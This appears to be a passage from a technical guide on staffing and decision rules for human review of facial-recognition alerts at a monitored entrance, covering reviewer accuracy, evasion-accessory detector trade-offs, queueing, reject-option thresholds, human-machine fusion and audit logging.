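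The test has to be long enough, because an average reviewer could easily beat an excellent one on a quiz with only 12 pairs. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes two versions of the passport task, each with 80 application photographs, for choosing which staff should do this job. An employer can select people with one version and use the other to check that they weren't just lucky.

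Some of the best reviewers have no training. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates et al., 2018) compared several groups on a difficult test. Super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, did better than students, as did facial examiners and reviewers. Fingerprint examiners did worse than these three groups, which suggests that experience of careful visual comparison isn't enough unless it involves faces. But individual scores varied widely, so testing each person is more reliable than going by job title.

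The evidence on training is less encouraging. White, Dunn and colleagues note that some recommended methods failed when researchers tested them. Noyes and Jenkins argue that only familiarity with the faces has produced a meaningful improvement. The seven passport examiners scored much better, but they could have been better at the task before anyone trained them.

More recent work gives some support to training reviewers to focus on particular facial features. Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which inexperienced reviewers became more accurate after researchers told them which features to concentrate on. A 2022 paper in UNSW's *Select Publications*, *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, extends the approach to masked faces. Noyes and Jenkins wrote before either study, so their conclusion now looks too pessimistic.

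Forensic examiners also compare faces feature by feature instead of relying on an overall impression. They can use a scar or mole that the software may ignore, which is especially useful when sunglasses hide the eyes. The method takes time, and White, Dunn and colleagues report that examiners' advantage is greatest when they have longer to look and good pictures. It therefore suits an investigator with a clear image from CCTV much better than a guard with a small, blurred face on a handheld screen.

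Feedback can help too, according to research that White, Dunn and colleagues cite, but ordinary review provides very little. If an employee wrongly rejects a match, the offender walks on and nobody tells the employee about the mistake. Test cases with known answers would provide feedback while also measuring performance.

### Combining judgements before anyone sees the score

Two people who discuss whether faces match don't necessarily get the full benefit of having two opinions. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which people working in pairs did better than individuals, but no better than the better partner or less well than independent judgements should have done. This is another reason for each person to record an answer, ideally on a scale of certainty, before they talk.

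The employer can then average the reviewers' ratings. If the reviewers are equally good and make independent errors, averaging $n$ ratings multiplies $d'$ by $\sqrt{n}$. For example, two such reviewers with a $d'$ of 1.24 and no bias towards either answer would each accept 27% of strangers and 73% of correct matches. If both must say yes, they accept 7% of strangers but only 54% of correct matches. If the employer instead averages their ratings and sets the cut-off to accept the same 7% of strangers, 61% of correct matches are accepted.

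Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. An average also couldn't replace agreement where the law requires two people to confirm a match separately, as Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require. But an investigation team that only has to decide which leads to follow could use the average.

Software can be one of the independent judges. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) reports that combining one examiner's answers with those of the leading algorithm gave perfect accuracy on the test, which neither achieved alone. It also reports that groups of people perform more predictably than individuals. However, the examiner and the algorithm judged the faces separately, which is very different from showing an employee an alert and asking whether they agree.

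Hiding the similarity score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement would make ordinary review more like that experiment. The evidence for this is indirect, since the labelling experiments show that a displayed decision influences people but didn't test showing it later. The change would take little effort to try, and the operator would have a record of how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the score.

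Even if the score is hidden, a guard whose handheld device buzzes only when the software finds a match knows the software's decision before looking at the faces. To keep the guard uncertain, the operator would also have to send some pairs that the software had rejected, including obvious strangers and close lookalikes. These extra cases would take up staff time, and on a busy day the guard might be judging one when a real offender came in. It would be safer to send them during quiet periods and to have the device move real alerts to the front of the queue without marking them as real.

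## A worked example: how many cases an entrance sends to its staff

Staff have less time for test cases when the system sends them more real ones. The entrance in this example is imaginary, and its figures are calculated.

Suppose the entrance checks 100,000 people a day against a watchlist, and 20 of them wear an accessory to evade recognition. Suppose also that the detector performs as well as the best one did on type 1, an unnamed attack in NIST's evasion test. Ngan and colleagues measured the same algorithm at two settings, and the operator could switch between them by changing one threshold.

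| | 1% false flags, 13% misses | 15.1% false flags, 1% misses |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged | about 1,000 | about 15,100 |
| Evaders flagged | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| Flags per evader found | 58 | about 760 |
| Staff time at 30 seconds a flag | 8.5 hours | 126 hours |

The stricter setting finds 2.4 more evaders a day but needs about 14,100 more reviews. That is roughly 5,900 reviews, or 49 hours of work, for each additional evader. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses might accept that workload, but a supermarket wouldn't.

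The 5,900 is an average over the move from one setting to the other. The figure is probably lower for the first additional evader and higher for the last, so an operator with the detector's full curve might find a better compromise between the two settings.

The detector would probably do worse at a real entrance at either setting, partly because some visitors wear accessories for innocent reasons. If 5% of visitors wore ordinary sunglasses and the detector flagged half of them, it would raise 2,500 more flags a day.

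### More evaders and longer reviews

If $p$ is the prevalence, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the false-flag rates at the two settings, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the detection rates, the number of extra reviews per additional evader is

$$1+\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{f_2-f_1}{d_2-d_1}$$

For this detector the second fraction is 0.141 divided by 0.12, or about 1.2.

| Evaders a day | Staff hours, 1% false flags | Staff hours, 1% misses | Extra reviews per additional evader |
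|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 126 | 58,750 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 126 | 5,875 |
| 200 | 9.8 | 127 | 587 |
| 2,000 | 22.7 | 140 | 59 |

The number of cases sent to staff hardly changes until evaders are common, but the value of reviewing them depends heavily on how many evaders there are. Operators can predict their staff costs quite well but seldom know how many evaders they have, so it is hard for them to judge whether the reviews are worth the cost.

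Staff hours rise in proportion to review time. With ten seconds per case, reviews would take 2.8 hours at the first setting and 42 hours at the second. With two minutes per case, which is realistic if a guard has to walk over and speak to the person, they would take 34 hours at the first setting and 504 hours at the second.

### What recapture saves

Suppose a screen asks flagged people to uncover their faces and look at the camera again, and this clears 90% of false flags before a reviewer sees them. The 90% is an assumption. Ngan and colleagues mention retaking pictures as a drawback of false flags, but did not test how many flags a second picture would clear.

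Reviews then fall to about 117 a day at the first setting, or one hour of work, and to 1,530 at the second, or 13 hours. Finding each additional evader takes about 590 reviews instead of 5,900. If recapture clears only half of the false flags, reviews at the second setting still take 63 hours a day. That could easily happen if the detector flags something people can't remove, such as a beard.

Some of this saving comes out of visitors' time. If each recapture takes 20 seconds, the second setting uses a total of 84 hours of their time a day.

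These figures also assume that no evader gets through the recapture. If the system only ran the detector again, and its errors on the two pictures were independent, 13% of the 17 evaders it caught at the first setting would pass. That is about two people, nearly as many as the stricter setting adds. The system should therefore clear a flag only after searching the watchlist with a picture of the uncovered face.

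### A lower match threshold for flagged faces

Some flagged people won't stop for a second picture. The operator could lower the match threshold for them, in case the accessory has reduced the similarity score only a little. If the watchlist has 1,000 faces, checking everyone takes 100 million comparisons a day.

| False match rate (FMR) | False candidates if the threshold applies to everyone | False candidates among the 1,017 flagged people only |
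|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 102 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,017 |

Moving the threshold from one in a million to one in 10,000 adds 9,900 false candidates a day if the operator does it for everyone, but only about 100 if it does it just for flagged faces. The stricter detector setting would undo much of this advantage because it flags 15 times as many people, producing about 1,500 false candidates at the same threshold.

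The real numbers would probably be higher, since software makes more false matches when part of the face is covered. It is also unclear how many of the 17 evaders the lower threshold would identify, but even if it identified only one, 100 reviews would be far better than 5,900.

### From hours to staff

Suppose the entrance is open for ten hours a day. At the 1% false-flag setting, without recapture, about 102 flags arrive each hour. One reviewer who takes 30 seconds per flag can clear 120 an hour, so one person seems enough.

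But flags don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, the average wait before a review begins is

$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s$$

where $s$ is the average review time and $\rho$ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy.

| Share of time busy | Average wait with 30-second reviews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
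| 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | 49.5 minutes |

Waits rise so sharply because a reviewer can't use quiet minutes to work on flags that haven't arrived yet. When several flags arrive together, the reviewer can only clear the backlog with spare capacity, and at 99% utilization there is almost none. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long but would rise in the same way.

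The single reviewer at this entrance is busy 85% of the time, so the average wait is nearly three minutes. Someone walking at a normal pace would be more than 200 metres away by then. A second reviewer reduces the average wait to about seven seconds. Both reviewers are then idle more than half the time and could use that time to judge test cases.

At the 1% miss setting, about 1,510 flags arrive each hour, enough to keep 12.6 reviewers busy. The average wait would be about 65 seconds with 13 reviewers and five seconds with 15. If each employee can review for seven hours of a shift, filling 15 posts for ten hours takes 22 people a day, while filling two posts takes three people.

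Bursts cause longer waits than these averages suggest. Suppose low sun shines through the doors and the detector raises 60 flags in five minutes. A single reviewer clears ten of them in that time, leaving 50. New flags then arrive at the usual 102 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 18 an hour and takes almost three hours to clear. A watchlist alert that joined the back of the queue when the burst ended would wait 25 minutes.

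The operator can prevent this by putting watchlist alerts at the front of the queue, so that they wait only for the reviewer to finish the current case. An evader's flag is harder to protect from delay, because it looks like the other 50. Dropping flags for people who have already left helps, as long as the system records those flags as unreviewed instead of cleared. Someone could also cause a burst deliberately by sending a group of friends through in dark glasses, so a sudden rise in flags is a reason to send more staff to the door.

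### Chow's rule for borderline matches

Reviewers have limited time for borderline matches, so the operator has to decide which scores to send them. The usual method comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) looked for the best such system by assigning penalties to errors and to rejections, where the machine declines to decide.

Let $p$ now stand for the probability that two pictures show the same person, given their similarity score. Let $C_m$ be the cost of a miss, $C_f$ the cost of a false match and $C_r$ the cost of a review. If the reviewer is never wrong, the expected costs are:

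- $(1-p)\,C_f$ if the system declares a match
- $p\,C_m$ if it declares no match
- $C_r$ if it sends the pair to a reviewer

Review is the cheapest choice when both of the automatic decisions cost more, which happens when

$$\frac{C_r}{C_m} < p < 1-\frac{C_r}{C_f}$$

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the same two limits. Scores with $p$ between them form the review band. The band disappears if $C_r$ reaches $C_mC_f/(C_m+C_f)$, because review then costs at least as much as the better automatic decision.

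Suppose a miss costs as much as 50 reviews and a false match as much as 200. The system should then send a pair to a reviewer if $p$ is between 2% and 99.5%. If each review cost ten times as much, the range would shrink to between 20% and 95%. At 40 times the original cost, the range would disappear, and the system would declare a match whenever $p$ was above 80%.

The software reports a similarity score, which the operator has to convert into $p$. The conversion depends on how common true matches are. Suppose a certain score is 1,000 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. At a site where one comparison in 1,000 is a true match, that score means $p$ is about 50%, so the operator should send the pair for review. If only one in 100,000 is a true match, $p$ is about 1% and the operator should ignore the pair. A review band copied from another site may therefore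 work badly, even with identical software.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the estimates of $p$ are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. But $p$ doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the upper limit is 80%, it makes no difference whether $p$ is 88% or 96%. The operator can therefore concentrate on checking $p$ for scores near the two limits.

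Weighing errors against staff time is often harder than estimating probabilities. Few managers could say how many minutes of staff time equal one false accusation against a customer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers methods that don't require a cost for each review, such as limiting the error rate or fixing the share of cases that the system decides alone. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the share sent for review in each class. Managers of an entrance with two reviewers could use such a limit, since they know roughly how many cases the reviewers can handle.

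### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The untrained reviewers that Edakoth and colleagues tested accepted 67% of same-person pairs and, in the strictest range (an FMR between one in 100,000 and one in a million), 21% of different-person pairs. If the entrance uses this range as its review band, 900 different-person pairs from its 100 million daily comparisons will fall in the band. Suppose, generously, that 100 same-person pairs also fall there each day.

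Reviewers with these error rates would correctly accept 67 of the 100 and wrongly accept 189 of the 900. Nearly three quarters of the people they accepted would be innocent, even though a 21% rate of wrongful acceptance sounds tolerable.

Let $h$ be the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer accepts and $a$ the share of different-person pairs. The expected cost of review is then

$$C_r+p\,(1-h)\,C_m+(1-p)\,a\,C_f$$

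With the same costs as before, review is now worthwhile only if $p$ is between 57% and 90%, rather than between 2% and 99.5%. The pairs at this entrance have an average $p$ of 10%. Reviewing all 1,000 pairs would cost the equivalent of 40,450 reviews, mostly because of the 189 false matches, while discarding them all without review would cost 5,000.

Review can still be the better choice if accepting a pair only leads to a polite request for identification. A false match might then cost as much as five reviews rather than 200, and reviewing the 1,000 pairs would cost 3,595, less than either automatic choice. How staff respond to an accepted match can matter more than where the operator sets the band.

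The calculation uses the same $h$ and $a$ for every pair, although reviewers find some pairs much harder than others. An operator should replace these values with ones measured by testing its own staff. It also has to count the extra workload, because reviewing the 1,000 borderline matches at 30 seconds each would raise the average wait with two reviewers from about seven seconds to more than a minute.

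### Uncertainty estimates

A high similarity score between two blurred pictures may mean little, so it helps to know how far the software can trust each picture.

*ScaleFace* (Kail, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2022) adds a small network that gives each picture a confidence value. During training, the software multiplies its similarity scores by this value before estimating who is in the picture. A high value makes the estimate more decisive, which improves the result if the software has the right person and worsens it if not. The network therefore learns to give low values to pictures that are likely to cause mistakes. Many of these were blurred or dark, or showed only part of the face.

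To test the uncertainty values, the researchers drew a rejection curve. They ranked pairs of pictures by uncertainty and discarded a growing share of the most uncertain ones, up to half of all pairs. At each step, they measured how many of the remaining same-person pairs the software accepted at a fixed rate of false acceptances. If the values are good, the curve rises quickly because the discarded pairs include most of the errors.

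The area under the curve summarises the result, and its best possible value is 1. When the software wrongly accepted one different-person pair in 10,000, discarding pairs at random gave 0.81 and ScaleFace gave 0.93. A much simpler measure gave 0.91. It is the overall size of the numbers in a face's template before the software rescales them to a standard size. An operator whose software already provides this measure could get most of the benefit without buying anything.

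A rejection curve leaves out the work of handling discarded pairs, which staff at an entrance would have to do. Discarding even 5% of the faces here would send them 5,000 cases a day. ScaleFace also can't replace an accessory detector, because Kail and colleagues did not test it on people who were trying to evade recognition.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the evidence fits more than one answer, from novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. Borderline matches are ambiguous. Many evasion accessories are closer to novelty, which in the paper includes inputs made to mislead the software. The paper notes that a separate filter placed before the recogniser can catch novelty but usually not ambiguity, because it has no access to the recogniser's output. The entrance therefore needs both an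 accessory detector and a review band for borderline matches.

### Human-machine fusion

Chow's rule gives the reviewer the final decision, but Knoche and Rigoll tested a rule that chooses between the software's answer and the reviewer's based on how certain each is. If the software's certainty is at least 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, its answer stands. Below that, the person's answer replaces it only if the person's certainty is above 0.11 and at least 0.05 higher than the software's. The 60 participants didn't see the software's answer, so it couldn't influence them.

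The rule improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of software and photographs and made no difference in the twelfth. But the gains varied greatly, as these results for 6,000 pairs that included masked faces show.

| Software | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with people | Human decisions used | Human decisions per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 73.53% | 75.88% | 1,871 | 13 |
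| FaceTrans | 85.63% | 85.70% | 778 | about 190 |
| ProdPoly | 91.30% | 91.35% | 325 | about 110 |

People helped the weakest software most. With the other two, most human decisions either agreed with the software or replaced right answers about as often as wrong ones. At 10.7 seconds per decision, the average in the study's first survey, each extra correct answer took a little over two minutes of human work with ArcFace and more than half an hour with FaceTrans.

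Knoche and Rigoll found the three limits by trying different values and don't report testing them on new pairs, so the gains may be slightly too high. The rule also relies on people knowing when they are right. In the first survey, participants' certainty correlated only moderately with their accuracy (0.44). An operator could instead weight each reviewer's answer by that person's record on test cases.

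### Deferring to busy or tired reviewers

Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases to hand to people, taking into account how likely those people are to be right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides cases among several reviewers, since the best one can't handle them all. It estimates each reviewer's chance of making a mistake on each case, then assigns the whole batch to minimise the cost of errors within everyone's workload limits. With nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

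Their system learns from past decisions and needs only one reviewer's answer per case, which most operators could supply. Most systems of this kind learn only from old records. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to learn which people are good at which tasks as they work, with long-run limits on each person's workload.

Reviewers also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated people whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls as they work through more cases. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and eventually drops towards 50%. Their system counts each person's cases and may stop sending difficult ones to someone who has done too many. It outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy, which is expected because accuracy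 varied in the simulation. Whether it would help at an entrance depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

A long queue has a similar effect, because each review delays the cases behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that reviewers should therefore check fewer AI outputs when the queue is congested. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule under which the system sends a case to a person only if the expected cost of a software error is greater than the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay it causes.

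In a simple version of their model, at most one review finishes in each period, with probability $\mu$, and each waiting case costs $c$ per period. If $b$ cases are already waiting and no more arrive, adding another costs $c\,(b+1)/\mu$ in delay. Suppose each review takes one period ($\mu = 1$) and $c$ is a fifth of the cost of a review. With 49 cases waiting, the delay from adding one more costs as much as ten reviews. For a perfect reviewer, Chow's band then shrinks from 2–99.5% to 22–94.5%.

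Saketos and colleagues tested the method with language models answering mathematical and medical questions, and with experts who were never wrong. Accounting for the queue made no difference when every review finished before the next question arrived, but became essential when reviews piled up.

If an entrance raises its threshold for review at busy times, an evader can take advantage by arriving at rush hour, a problem that doesn't arise when the cases are questions. The operator should therefore keep some review capacity for randomly selected cases, however long the queue is. None of these deferral studies tested people reviewing faces, so their percentages are a poor basis for planning staff numbers.

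### What to log

An operator can replace most of the assumed figures above with its own if it records:

- how many people passed, and how many had faces the system couldn't check
- the detector score, the best match score, and the thresholds and software version in use
- the camera, the time and the lighting
- whether the person gave a second picture, what they removed, and what the new search found
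- how long the case waited, how long the review took, and whether the person had already left
- each reviewer's first answer and certainty, before seeing anyone else's
- who the person turned out to be and how staff established it, with "unknown" as a permitted answer
- the results of test cases and of staged passes by enrolled volunteers

Most of this record-keeping doesn't require storing pictures of innocent people. The operator needs scores for everyone who passes, including people the system didn't flag, to calculate how many cases a lower threshold would have produced.

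The log also needs random audits of unflagged faces. Saketos and colleagues explain that when a system gets the correct answer only for the cases it sends to people, a few lucky results can make it overconfident about one kind of case. It then stops sending that kind for review, so it gets no further results that could correct the mistake. Their method avoids this by assuming the worst about any kind of case that people have seldom reviewed.

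However, audits find few evaders. At the 1% false-flag setting, about 99,000 people a day go unflagged, and 2.6 of them are evaders. Checking 500 of the unflagged people at random each day would take more than four hours at 30 seconds each and would find one evader roughly every 76 days. If a month of these checks found no evaders, the operator could conclude only that the system was probably missing fewer than about 20 a day.

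Auditing a larger share of the people who came close to being flagged is more efficient. The operator could audit 200 of the 990 unflagged people with the highest detector scores and 300 of everyone else. To estimate the total, it would count each evader found in the first group as about five people and each one found in the second as about 327. This calculation requires each person's chance of selection, so the log must record it.

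The auditor has to be at the door because a picture can't show intent. Auditing live also avoids storing images of people who matched nobody.

Staged passes measure the missed-attack rate (APCER) much faster. If volunteers wearing one type of accessory walk through 300 times and the detector misses 13% of them, the true rate for that accessory is probably between 9% and 17%. But staged passes cover only the accessories the operator has thought of, so the operator still needs the random audits to find the others.
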